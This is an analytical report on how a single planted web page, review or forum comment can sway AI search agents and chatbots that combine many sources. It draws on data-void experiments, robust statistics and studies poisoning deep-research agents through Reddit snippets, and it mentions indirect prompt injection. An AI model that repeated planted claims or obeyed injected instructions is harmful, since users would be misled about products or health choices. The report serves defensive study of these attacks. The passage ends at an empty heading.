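# How far one planted source can move an AI agent's conclusion from many sources

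## Agents that draw one conclusion from many sources

An aggregating agent is an AI system that reads several sources and returns one conclusion, such as an answer, a score, a recommendation or a paragraph on what people think. Chatbots that search the web do this, and so do search engines that show a summary above their links. Anyone can publish a web page or write a review, so the agent's sources may include one written by someone who wants to steer its conclusion. That source is a planted item. Any source that person doesn't control is an honest item, whether or not it is correct. This report covers how far a single planted item can move the conclusion and what could limit its effect.

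In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, acted on a tip from Lily Ray, a specialist in search-engine optimisation, and planted a false article on a personal website with little traffic. The article, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", ranked Germain first, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place. Lower in the ranking were some invented reporters and some real ones who had agreed to the use of their names. The article took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

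Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's Gemini reproduced the planted article almost word for word, and that one chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, did not repeat it, either because it discounted the page or because it was slower to pick it up. If Claude never retrieved the article, the result doesn't show how it treats a bad source.

### Data voids

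Germain's article succeeded because it had no competition. Google's figures showed a flat line for search interest in the topic, and an agent looking for a ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists would have found only one document with an answer. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" for this in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines it as a search term for which the relevant data is limited, non-existent or deeply problematic.

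In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) deliberately created 56 data voids (an LLM, or large language model, is the program that writes a chatbot's text). Each was based on a harmless made-up claim, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. The researchers published one web page per void, waited 25 days, then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and skeptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers.

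"Turned up" includes answers that cited the page, answers that used its content without a citation, and a handful that only listed the link. Of the 149 answers that carried the page's content, 40 also included a warning or a hedge. The other 109, about 22% of the 504 answers, repeated the invention with no sign of doubt. That is a large share for one page, though well below Germain's near-total success.

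Guerra and colleagues used five types of void, taken from Golebiewski and boyd. A void can open when news breaks before reliable reports exist, or when someone coins a term and is the only person writing about it. It can also open when serious writers drop an old term that the public still searches for, or when a familiar idea acquires a second name that leads to different pages. The fifth type involves questions so loaded that reputable sources never address them in those words. The planted pages did best on breaking news and worst on the loaded questions, where the chatbots' own safeguards may have helped them resist the pages.

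How often ordinary users run into a data void is harder to say. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* reports Google's statement that roughly 15% of searches in 2025 had never been made before. That figure overstates how often users hit voids, because a newly worded search can be about a topic that thousands of good pages already cover. But voids do matter outside staged experiments. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small peer-reviewed study of chatbots that referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, found little evidence that Russian actors had manipulated the models by flooding the web. Gaps in credible coverage could explain the references instead.

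### One item among many

A void is the adversary's best case. When someone asks about a popular product or a well-known medicine, the agent finds more honest items than planted ones. Guerra and colleagues leave open how much a single planted item can do there. They point out that success varied a great deal from topic to topic within their voids, so comparing a void with a different, well-covered topic would mix up the effect of the topic with the effect of competition from honest items.

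One of the authors' breaking-news pages tied a nonsensical claim about an acrylic-nails company to the Epstein files, which the press had covered heavily. The page appeared in 11.1% of answers. This fits the idea that honest coverage crowds out a planted page, but it is a single topic and the authors call the case anecdotal.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a rival hot-dog article claiming first place, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. Germain told Scientific American that this was because the BBC story and a few blog posts had by then repeated the original ranking, even though the BBC story said it was false. If that is right, the chatbot gave more weight to how many pages mentioned the claim than to what those pages said about it. Gizmodo, however, found that Google's summary had stopped naming any journalist, and that ChatGPT, when pressed, traced the ranking to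 a single misleading or humorous source. The companies may have intervened, or the debunking articles may have filled the gap in available information, and an outsider can't tell which.

The best available comparison comes from Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They wrote posts on three topics, placed them on nine publishing platforms, and queried ten AI-search services every day for a week. One topic was an invented concept with no earlier presence on the web. Another was a matter of opinion that people had already discussed at length. The researchers seeded each post with distinctive phrases so that they could recognise its content in an answer. They then took, for each service, the answers from the first day it cited any of their posts onward:

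| Topic | Answers citing a planted post | Answers repeating a planted phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion, much discussed | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The drop from the first row to the last suggests that existing material dilutes new posts, but the middle row doesn't fit this explanation, because the invented product also had no earlier presence and its phrases still rarely reached the answers. Liu and colleagues therefore decline to name a single cause. They also planted nine posts per topic, so even the last row does not isolate the effect of a single post.

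For example, suppose an agent reads ten reviews of a countertop blender to advise a user on whether to buy it. Nine reviews are honest, with scores of 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2 stars, which average 4. The tenth is by someone who sells a competing blender, who gives it one star and writes that the motor began to smoke in the first week. If k is the number of items the agent reads and k' is the number of planted ones, then k = 10 and k' = 1.

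### From question to conclusion

Most web-searching agents follow the same steps. Software rewrites the user's question into one or more search queries, and a search engine returns candidate pages. A program called a reranker scores the pages for relevance and credibility and keeps the top k. The agent then puts the text of those pages, or extracts from it, into the language model's context, which is all the text the model can use as it writes. The model writes one conclusion, often with citations. Fetching documents and having a model answer from them is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A shop that summarises its own reviews can skip the search and give the reviews directly to the model.

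In the basic version of this design, the model reads the ten blender reviews as one long text, and no rule gives each review equal weight. The planted review's influence depends on how the model responds to the whole text.

It is hard to observe k from outside. Liu and colleagues counted citations on ten services and found averages from 6.5 per question on Alibaba's Qwen to 52.2 on xAI's Grok, with ChatGPT at 12.6. Citations are only a rough guide, since an agent can retrieve a page and never cite it. Guerra and colleagues examined ChatGPT's search logs on a set of deliberately difficult questions, and their comparison covered 229 cited pages and 9,358 that ChatGPT had retrieved but not cited. Still, ten reviews is realistic for a short search. One planted item would then be 10% of the list, compared with about 2% of a list of 52. Whether the item's influence shrinks in proportion to its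 share depends on how the agent combines its sources. For simple combining rules, statisticians measure this vulnerability with the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can push a summary statistic arbitrarily far.

A planted item has to get through two stages. The agent must retrieve it and show it to the model, an event called exposure, and the model must then give it enough weight to change the result. Since an item the model never sees cannot move anything, the chance of movement is a product:

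P(moved) = P(exposure) × P(moved | exposure)

The second factor is the chance that the item moves the model's conclusion once the model has seen it. A low overall rate can come from either factor, and the remedies differ. In the data-void study, 15 of the 56 planted pages were on new sites that nobody had submitted to a search engine, and none of those 15 appeared in an answer. Excluding these pages, which probably never reached the chatbots, raises the rate from 31% to 42.3% without any change in how easily the chatbots were swayed. In the blender example, the model is certain to see the item, so only the weight it gives the item matters.

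### What counts as movement

"Moved" means something different for each kind of conclusion.

A factual conclusion, such as whether the blender's jug can go in a dishwasher, either changes or stays the same. A score can move by different amounts. If an agent would have given the blender 4.0 stars and now gives 3.5, the score has moved by half a star. A ranking moves when products change places, and the change that usually matters is at the top, because many users will only look at the first product named.

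Measuring whether a planted source has moved a summary of opinion takes more judgement than measuring a changed star rating. The summary has moved if it misstates how common or how serious a view is among the honest items. Suppose one of ten blender reviews is planted and reports a smoking motor. If the agent writes that most owners like the blender and that one reports a smoking motor, it has included the planted review but described the ten reviews accurately, and a reader gets roughly the right picture. If it writes "owners praise its power but warn of overheating", the model has invented nothing, but half of its summary is based on one review in ten.

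Planted content can appear in an agent's answer without changing its conclusion. Guerra and colleagues count an attack as successful when the planted content or its link appears at all. Liu and colleagues count citations and repeated phrases. Neither figure gives the share of users who received a different verdict because of the planted content. An attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the adversary's aim is met, so it means little unless that aim is stated.

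Movement is measured from the conclusion the agent would have reached from the honest items alone, whether or not that conclusion is true. If all nine honest reviewers had overlooked a real fault in the motor, the planted review could move the agent towards the right answer, and that would still count as movement.

Answers can also change without an adversary, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Guerra and colleagues reran their questions daily and took their final measurements only after more than 80% of outcomes matched those of the previous run on all three chatbots. The flip rate is the share of questions on which adding the planted item changes the agent's verdict, beyond the changes that rerunning alone produces.

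### What the adversary can do

The adversary controls one item and may write anything in it, including false test results, an invented expert or an emotional personal story. The honest items are usually public, so the adversary can read them first and tailor its item to them. The adversary cannot alter the other sources, the search engine, the agent's software or the model. Someone who posts under ten names controls ten items, which is a stronger attack.

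Both research groups set limits close to these. The attacker in Guerra and colleagues' study can publish on the web but has no privileged access to the chatbots, and the publisher in Liu and colleagues' study has only ordinary accounts on public platforms. Guerra and colleagues also help their data-void attacker by assuming that somebody has already prompted the user to ask about the invented term, perhaps in a parents' forum. The blender seller doesn't need this help, because people already ask about blenders. Published rules don't take this power away. Google now lists attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in its search results as spam, but it can apply that rule only when it recognises a page as such an attempt.

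A planted item can make a false claim, as the review of the smoking motor does, or it can contain an instruction to the model, such as a line telling it to disregard the other reviews and advise against buying. Security researchers call the second method indirect prompt injection. It succeeds when the model obeys text that it should have treated only as material to read. A model that never obeyed such text would still have to judge the claim about the smoking motor, because the user asked it to weigh claims, and a false claim from a stranger can look exactly like a true one.

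## How far one value can move an average, a median or a trimmed mean

If an agent ignored the text of the blender reviews and only averaged their star ratings, anyone could calculate the planted review's effect by hand. Statisticians have studied this simpler problem since the 1960s in robust statistics, the design of methods that still give sensible answers when some of the data are wrong. They mostly had accidental errors in mind. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, lists misplaced decimal points and copying errors, and estimates that 5–10% of the values in a typical data set are wrong. An adversary is worse because it can pick the most damaging value, but much of the theory covers that case too, since its limits hold for the worst value anyone could insert.

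### Three rules and ten ratings

The mean is the sum of the ratings divided by the number of ratings. The median is the middle rating when the ratings are sorted, or the average of the two middle ones if there is an even number of them. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of ratings from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest. Here it drops one from each end.

The nine honest blender ratings were 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2. This is what each rule returns after someone adds a tenth:

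| Planted rating | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4 | 4.14 |
| 1 star | 3.7 | 4 | 3.875 |
| 2 stars | 3.8 | 4 | 3.875 |
| 3 stars | 3.9 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 4 stars | 4.0 | 4 | 4.125 |
| 5 stars | 4.1 | 4 | 4.25 |

Suppose the agent recommends any product that scores 3.8 or above. The rival's one-star review lowers the mean enough that the agent no longer recommends the product, but it doesn't change the verdict based on the median or the trimmed mean. A two-star review would have left the mean at exactly 3.8, so the agent would still have recommended the product.

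The trimmed mean fell by 0.27 of a star, almost as much as the mean, which fell by 0.3. Trimming removes only one low rating, so it removed the planted 1 and kept the honest 2 that it would otherwise have removed. The recommendation from the trimmed mean held because that mean started higher, but with a cut-off of 3.9 it would have flipped too.

When a verdict depends on a cut-off, a small change in the score can flip the verdict or leave it unchanged. With nine honest ratings and a cut-off of 3.8, a planted one-star rating flips the verdict based on the mean only if the honest ratings average between 3.8 and about 4.11. With 99 honest ratings, the range is 3.8 to about 3.83. A flip rate measured over many products therefore depends on how many of them have scores near the cut-off, as well as on how far their scores move.

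### The pull of a single value

The table is a rough version of what statisticians call a sensitivity curve. The American statistician John Tukey proposed it around 1970, according to Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*. It plots the effect of one added value x on a rule T, multiplied by the number of values n so that small and large data sets are comparable:

SC(x) = n × [T(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, x) − T(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

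For the mean, this is x minus the honest mean, a straight line that never levels off. A one-star rating gives 1 − 4 = −3, and dividing by ten gives the drop of 0.3. A five-star rating gives only +1, so a rival can pull a well-liked product's mean down three times as far as its maker can push it up. The median's curve is flat at zero here because four honest ratings of 4 fill the middle. The trimmed mean's curve slopes between 2 and 5 and is flat outside that range, so even a rating of minus one million, if the scale allowed it, would lower the trimmed mean no more than a 2 would.

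Hampel's influence function is the version for very large data sets. It replaces the actual ratings with F, the distribution they come from, and measures how fast the result changes as a tiny share t of the data moves to the value x. If Δₓ stands for data that all sit at x, then

IF(x) = limit, as t goes to 0, of [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t

The mean's influence function at a value x is again x minus the mean. The median's is 1/(2f) for any value above the median and −1/(2f) for any value below it, where f is the density of the honest data at the median, or how closely the values cluster there. The trimmed mean's influence function rises in a straight line through the middle of the data and goes flat at the trimming points. For bell-shaped data with a standard deviation of 1, the influence function's maximum size is about 1.6 for a mean that trims 10% from each end and about 1.25 for the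 median.

Trimming limits how far an extreme value can move the mean but doesn't eliminate its effect, which surprised people at the time. Tukey had thought dropping the extremes was too drastic and had suggested replacing each one with the nearest remaining value, a method known as Winsorizing. Huber notes that trimming turned out to do exactly what Winsorizing was supposed to do.

### How many planted values break a rule

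Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics*, defines the breakdown point as the smallest share m/n of the values that can move the result without limit when replaced with arbitrary values. Hampel (1971) introduced a definition for large samples in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*. Davies and Gather (2005) credit the simpler version for finite data sets to Donoho in 1982 and to Donoho and Huber in 1983.

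One bad value can break the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches zero as the data set grows. A trimmed mean that drops g values from each end breaks with g + 1 bad values, because one then remains after trimming. The median breaks when about half the values are bad. With ten values, it takes one bad value to break the mean, two to break the trimmed mean in the blender example and five to break the median. In the definition, bad values replace honest ones, whereas the blender seller adds a bad one. The thresholds are still the same if k' counts the planted items among all k that the agent reads.

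Half is also the largest share of planted values that any rule can withstand if adding ten to every value adds ten to its result. Once planted values are in the majority, no one can tell from the numbers alone which group is honest. One person can create that majority by posting under enough names.

A high breakdown point guarantees that a few bad values can't move an estimate without limit, but it doesn't guarantee that the shift will be small. Huber, who helped found robust statistics, calls it as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point close to 50% as to uncritically use a method that breaks down below 5%.

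### Bounded ratings and unbounded prices

Star ratings can't break any of these rules in the strict sense, because an average of numbers between 1 and 5 always stays in that range. Replacing one of n ratings moves their mean by at most the range divided by n. On a five-star scale, that is 4/10, or 0.4 of a star, with ten ratings and about 0.08 with 52. Differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data, starts from the same kind of limit.

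Prices have no such ceiling. Suppose the agent collects nine honest quotes for the blender: $90, $92, $95, $98, $100, $102, $105, $108 and $110. Their mean, median and trimmed mean are all $100. If someone plants a quote of $10,000, the mean rises to $1,090, the median to $101 and the trimmed mean to $101.25. If the planted quote were $1 million instead, the mean would pass $100,000, but the median and trimmed mean would still be $101 and $101.25.

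Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, measured the same contrast on panels of three AI models that grade other models' answers. They compared the mean grade with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the grades. When they replaced grades with bad values that stayed on the scale, either all zeros or the mirror image of the right grade, the two rules' typical errors differed by at most 0.3 points. When the bad values could be any size, the gap was much larger. On one data set, with 40% of grades corrupted, the mean's typical error was about 4,951 points and the geometric median's was 9.2.

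That is a ratio of about 540, but an error of 9.2 still makes the result useless on a scale from 0 to 4. The error is this large because a small panel can often have a corrupted majority. If each of three graders has a 40% chance of being corrupted, at least two will be corrupted about 35% of the time. A simple check would probably have prevented the mean's worst errors, since software can reject a grade of 5,000 on a four-point scale. A blender's price is harder to check because it has no fixed maximum.

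A common rule for removing outliers before averaging is to delete anything more than three standard deviations from the mean, but this rule can't remove any value from a set of ten. An outlier also inflates the standard deviation, so a single value can be at most (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, or 2.85 for n = 10. Rousseeuw tries the rule on the logarithms of ten incomes, nine of them between about $14,000 and $35,000 and one of about $4 million. The largest is only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, so it stays in. When Rousseeuw instead measures distance from the median and uses a measure of spread based on the middle half of the data, the same income scores 31.

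### The median's worst case

When several values are bad, but too few to make the median break down, the median can move only by a limited amount. This limit is easy to derive from a model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, in which a share e of the data can be anything and the remaining share, 1 − e, is uncorrupted.

Write G(b) for the share of honest values at or below some number b. The adversary does most to raise the median by placing every planted value above all the honest ones. Half of all the data must still lie at or below the new median b, and that half is now entirely honest. So

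(1 − e) × G(b) = 1/2, which gives G(b) = 1 / (2(1 − e))

With one planted item in ten, e = 0.1 and G(b) = 0.556, so the adversary can raise the median at most to the 55.6th percentile of the honest data or lower it at most to the 44.4th. In the price example, five of the nine honest quotes (55.6%) lie below the new median of $101. Each planted item moves the median half a place along the honest ordering.

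The median can move further as the planted share grows. With 2% of the values planted, it can rise no higher than the 51st percentile of the honest data. That limit rises to the 67th percentile at 25% planted and the 83rd at 40%. At 50%, the median can reach the top of the honest data, and beyond that the adversary can set it to any value.

No comparable rule has a smaller worst-case shift than the median, at least when the honest data are symmetric with a single peak. *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) proves this by constructing contaminated data with two equally good explanations. The honest values could centre on a low number, with the planted ones above it, or on a higher number, with the planted ones below it. A rule gives the same answer in both cases, and the two centres are so far apart that this answer must miss at least one of them by at least the median's worst-case shift.

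The agent can use this reasoning without knowing which review is planted. If it removes any one of the ten blender ratings, the median of the remaining nine will be either the fifth or the sixth of the original ten in order. Both are 4, so the honest median is 4 whichever review the rival wrote. The mean of the remaining nine ranges from 3.56 to 4.0 depending on which rating is removed, so it could fall on either side of the 3.8 cut-off. For a yes-or-no question, the median becomes a majority vote, and the agent can tell from the winning margin whether one planted source could have changed the result.

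### What robustness costs

When no values are planted and the data follow a bell curve, the median is less precise than the mean. Rousseeuw gives its efficiency as 64%, which means the median of 100 values is about as precise as the mean of 64. Light trimming loses much less precision. Hampel describes calculations by Tukey in which up to 10% of the data came from a bell curve three times as wide as the rest. At 10%, the mean's efficiency fell to about 70%, below the median's, while a mean with 6% trimmed from each end stayed above about 95% at every level up to 10%. In the grading experiments, Acharya and colleagues found that the geometric median raised the error on clean data by at most 6.4%, and usually by about 1%.

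Split opinion is a bigger problem for the median. Suppose five honest owners give the blender 5 stars and four give it 1, perhaps because some units have a faulty seal. The median is 5. One planted 1-star review lowers it to 3, and a second lowers it to 1. The first planted review moves the mean only from 3.22 to 3.0. The percentile limit still holds, since that review moves the median only half a place along the honest ordering, but that half place now falls in the gap between the 1-star and 5-star ratings. The influence formula shows the same effect, because f is small and 1/(2f) is large when few honest values lie near the median. Products that people either love or hate are common enough that an agent should check the spread of ratings before treating the median as safe.

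When data are skewed, the median may not be the figure the reader needs. Suppose seven of nine owners spent nothing on repairs in the first year, one spent $60 and one spent $120. The average cost is $20, but the median is zero and the trimmed mean is $8.57. A buyer budgeting for repairs needs the $20, which the other two figures understate because they leave out some or all of the repair costs. Hampel says robust methods don't apply to data such as incomes if the goal is the true average. The advice there is to take great care over the extreme values and "otherwise hope and pray".

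Medians of star ratings are also coarse. Many decent products would have a median of 4, so an agent that ranked blenders by median rating would produce many ties.

Huber reports that Tukey advised running both kinds of method routinely and worrying only when their results differ enough to matter. An agent could do this with little computation. In the blender example, the mean and the median lead to opposite decisions about recommending the product, so the agent has good reason to look at the one-star review before answering. They also lead to opposite decisions about the love-it-or-hate-it blender before anyone plants a review, so a difference is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack.

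### Where the comparison with text fails

This arithmetic assumes that the other nine values stay fixed. A planted text, unlike a one-star rating, can in effect lower the other values. If the rival writes that the maker's own staff wrote the five-star reviews, a model that treats the claim as true will discount those reviews, even though the rival didn't alter them. The median doesn't protect against this, because the attack changes the honest values before any rule combines them.

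A language model reading ten reviews together also doesn't give each review a fixed weight. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to estimate one document's effect on a RAG system's answer. The method compares the model's output with and without the document, for many selections of the other documents, and averages the differences. A mean of ten ratings wouldn't need this averaging, because each rating has a weight of one tenth whatever the others are.

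*MaxShapley* (2025) notes that a source's contribution varies partly because retrieved sources overlap with and complement each other to some degree. A claim that a motor smokes might have little effect beside reviews from nine satisfied owners, but much more if one honest reviewer had mentioned a burning smell. A document with a small average effect over many selections of sources may therefore still have a large effect in the set the agent happens to read.

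Free text has no natural order, so a set of written comments such as "blends ice well", "the jug leaks" and "the motor smoked" has no median. Even with numbers, the median is less clearly defined once each review has several scores. A review that gives 0 for power and 5 for ease of cleaning may look unremarkable on each score but very odd as a pair, which is why Acharya and colleagues prefer the geometric median to a separate median for each score.

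*PRA-RAG* (2026) uses distances to find a substitute for the median of a set of texts. It takes small groups of the retrieved texts and converts each group into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. It then finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of these points and uses its centre. Like the median, this centre relies on a majority, but it also depends on how well the embedding separates true claims from false ones, and a false review of a blender can share most of its words with an honest one.

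The arithmetic applies again if the agent reads and scores each review separately before combining the scores by a fixed rule, because the planted review can then affect only its own score.

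## How a planted item reaches the agent

In the blender example, the model is given all ten reviews at the start. An agent that searches the web has to find the planted item first. A moderator may delete the item, a search engine may never index it, or the agent's queries may return other pages. Even if the agent retrieves the page with the planted item, it may cut the planted passage when it shortens the results to fit the model's context.

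A planted item must get through all of this before the model is exposed to it. Its overall success rate is the chance of exposure times the chance of success once exposed. For example, a comment that reaches the model in 60% of runs and succeeds in half of those has an overall success rate of 30%. If it reached the model in only 20% of runs, that rate would fall to 10%, even if the model responded to the comment as before.

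Many attack experiments start with the planted text already among the agent's documents, so they measure only the second factor. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, Cornell Tech, 2026) measures both factors.

### Pages that keep coming back

An adversary can't know how a user will word a question or which searches the agent will run, but this matters less if the agent keeps retrieving the same pages anyway. Zhang and colleagues looked for such pages in the searches of deep-research agents, which split a question into many searches and write a long report with citations. They ran three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) with Google search results and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

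Each agent answered 176 questions in 11 clusters. Each cluster consisted of rewordings of one to three basic questions, such as how to cancel Xfinity internet service or which dating apps are best for divorced men over 50. The researchers counted how often user-generated content (pages the public can add text to) came up. Reddit supplied more than half of these pages for every agent.

They define a page's recurrence as the share of a cluster's questions for which the agent retrieves it:

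recurrence = questions that retrieve the page / questions in the cluster

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 rewordings of a question about two vacuum cleaners, so that video has a recurrence of 1. In the table, a page counts as recurring if it was retrieved for at least two questions in a cluster.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 28.4 | 5.9 |
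| User-generated share of retrieved pages | 16.7% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| Recurring user-generated pages | 54 | 163 | 40 |
| Clusters with at least one such page | 10 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

The number of recurring user-generated pages varied widely by topic. STORM had 48 on cancelling Xfinity but only one on weight-loss supplements, and the other two agents had none on supplements. The authors suggest that health authorities' websites fill the results on that topic. Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 recurring pages, so a comment on one of them could reach both agents.

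These figures probably overstate how predictable agents are in general. The researchers chose topics where they expected user-generated content to be common, and rewordings of one question should return similar pages. People who ask different questions about blenders may send an agent to quite different threads.

### Thirteen added words

Zhang and colleagues put software between each agent and the search engine, and posted nothing on the live web. When the search results included a chosen page, the software added about 13 words to the page's snippet (the short extract shown with a link) to promote an invented product or business. For each agent and cluster, the chosen page was the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in earlier runs with unaltered results.

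| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports citing the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Reports naming the invented item, given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Reports naming the invented item, overall | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

A mention means that the report names the invented item. No report named the item when the agent had not been exposed to it, so the last row equals the first row multiplied by the third.

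According to the abstract, the agents cited the planted text in 38–51% of reports. In the results table, that range is the mention rate given exposure, as in the third row above. Across all runs, the mention rate was 22–37% and the citation rate was 34–61%. Anyone who reads the abstract's figure as the overall mention rate will overstate that rate by about 30% to 75%, depending on the agent.

Several features of the test help the adversary. The researchers picked their target pages from the agents' own search records, while an outsider would have to guess the pages by running similar searches. They also put the added words straight into the snippet, whereas a real search engine selects which part of a page to quote and might not select a new comment. No moderator could delete the added words. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test how long such comments would survive on a real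 forum, or how search results change over time.

GPT-4o-mini is also an old model. OpenAI released it in 2024, and commercial agents now use much stronger models, so the mention rates given exposure may no longer apply. The exposure rates may change less because they depend heavily on the search engine, although a different model would write different queries.

When the researchers altered three pages per cluster instead of one, exposure rose to between 66% and 88% and overall mentions to between 33% and 46%. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it retrieved it. OmniThink keeps only the passages most similar in meaning to the section it is writing, which filtered out some of the planted text.

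The topic also affected how often agents named the planted item after exposure. They named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45–100% of exposed runs, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0–30%. The authors conjecture that the model is more sceptical of an unknown coin. In the vacuum-cleaner cluster, the rate was 14–18% for the two agents that saw the planted text. Those questions asked which of two named products is better, which leaves little room for a third. A planted product would probably be easier to get into the answer to an open question, such as "which blender should I buy?"

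### Longer threads and more varied questions

A snippet is so short that 13 extra words make up a large part of it. To see whether more honest text would drown out the planted text, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, and added about 130 words at the end. They did this to three pages per cluster. (In the abstract they describe this as poisoning an entire subreddit, one of Reddit's topic forums, but the results table is for three pages.)

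When the agents retrieved the planted text, it made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of everything they retrieved. Co-STORM still named the invented item in 52.5% of those reports, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%. Those rates are 9 to 12 points lower than in the three-page snippet test. Across all reports, whether or not the agent retrieved the planted text, the rates were 18.8% for Co-STORM, 30.7% for STORM and 18.3% for OmniThink.

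The chance of a mention didn't shrink in proportion to the planted item's share of the text. STORM named the invented item in nearly a third of its reports when the planted text made up about one word in 200. A value with that share would have almost no influence on an average, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a report can name an item once and give it little weight.

The last experiment began with complaints from real forums. By June 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers had banned discussion of peptides because companies were posting so much disguised promotion for them, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Zhang and colleagues then took 460 questions from Reddit posts about supplements and similar compounds, choosing compounds with little or no authoritative evidence. They ran the questions through Co-STORM and inserted a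 short text about a made-up compound into the search snippets.

The agent was exposed to the planted item on 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%), and 46 reports (10%) named the compound. When exposed, the agent named it 46.5% of the time, close to its rate of 50.6% in the main experiment. The overall rate was two-thirds lower than in that experiment, almost entirely because exposure fell from 60.6%. If exposure had stayed at that level, about 28% of the reports would have named the compound. The authors attribute the lower rates to the greater variety of the questions, which supports the suspicion that rewordings inflate exposure.

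Ten percent is still a worrying rate for advice on what to ingest. But the researchers deliberately chose compounds with thin evidence, so these questions were close to data voids. A question about a common painkiller would bring up many more reliable sources.

### What a mention changes

A mention may add one entry to a report without changing its conclusion. Co-STORM's report on Mexican restaurants near Austin opened with the same well-known local restaurant before and after the attack, but the attacked version added an invented one further down as "highly recommended". In the report on dating apps for divorced men over 50, the same agent presented an invented app as the top choice, which changed the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues count both cases as mentions and don't report the share of each.

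In the supplement experiment, 10% of Co-STORM's reports contained the fake compound's name. The paper describes this as Co-STORM recommending the compound. In the published example, the report keeps its summary of user ratings for a real drug and adds that some people switched to the fake compound and had better results. That could mislead a reader, but it is weaker than advice to take the compound.

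The researchers also measured how similar each successfully attacked report was to the clean report on the same question. Similarity averaged 0.86 to 0.89, where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for clean reports on different questions in the same cluster. The researchers conclude that software comparing reports wouldn't notice the attack. The high similarity is also consistent with most of the report staying the same. But the researchers didn't compare the verdicts of the attacked and clean reports, so the study doesn't establish how often one comment changed an agent's conclusion.

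### Where commercial services get their citations

Zhang and colleagues couldn't alter what commercial agents retrieve without publishing false text, which they considered unethical, so they counted the sources those agents cited for the same 176 questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research cited user-generated pages in 12.1% of its 5,157 citations, and one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity appeared in its answers to 19 questions. OpenAI Deep Research cited only three such pages in 748 citations, or 0.4%. It may have read more of them than it cited, but the gap suggests developers can do a lot to control which sources reach their agents' answers.

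Liu and colleagues at Fudan University measured this on a larger scale. In March 2026 they put 120 questions about products, technical details, news and opinions to ten AI-search services and collected 17,211 citations of 6,356 web domains. The 20 most-cited domains accounted for 20.5% of citations on DeepSeek, the least concentrated service, and 70.8% on Baidu's Wenxin, the most concentrated. The services had few of their most-cited domains in common, and some cited their owners' sites more than other services did. Baidu's own domains received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their share on other services.

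On average, ordinary users can publish on 12.7 of a service's top 20 domains. The researchers tried to open accounts and post harmless messages on 22 publishing platforms, and found low or medium barriers to both on 15 of them. Reddit, the most-cited domain on Grok and Google's AI search, was one of the harder places to post. It requires new users to earn points from other members, and its moderators delete many posts. The Cornell simulations did not include these obstacles, which matters because most of the user-generated pages in them came from Reddit.

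Citations can also be concentrated in a few domains but spread across many pages. Reddit contains an enormous number of threads, so an adversary who knows that a service often cites Reddit can't predict from that alone which thread it will read next. Recurrence is the more useful measure here because it counts individual pages.

For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The services cited a fairly narrow set of domains repeatedly and a large number of others only rarely. An agent that draws on the rarely cited domains is harder to target in advance. A detection tool classified about 16% of all the cited sources as AI-generated.

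In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches and examined the AI summaries that Google displayed above its results. Of the domains those summaries cited, 29.8% were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same search. An adversary who studied only that page would miss many of the sources the summary used. The cited domains also had higher credibility scores on average than the ordinary results, but each score covers a whole domain, so an honest comment and a planted one in the same thread get the same score.

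### Posts on the live web

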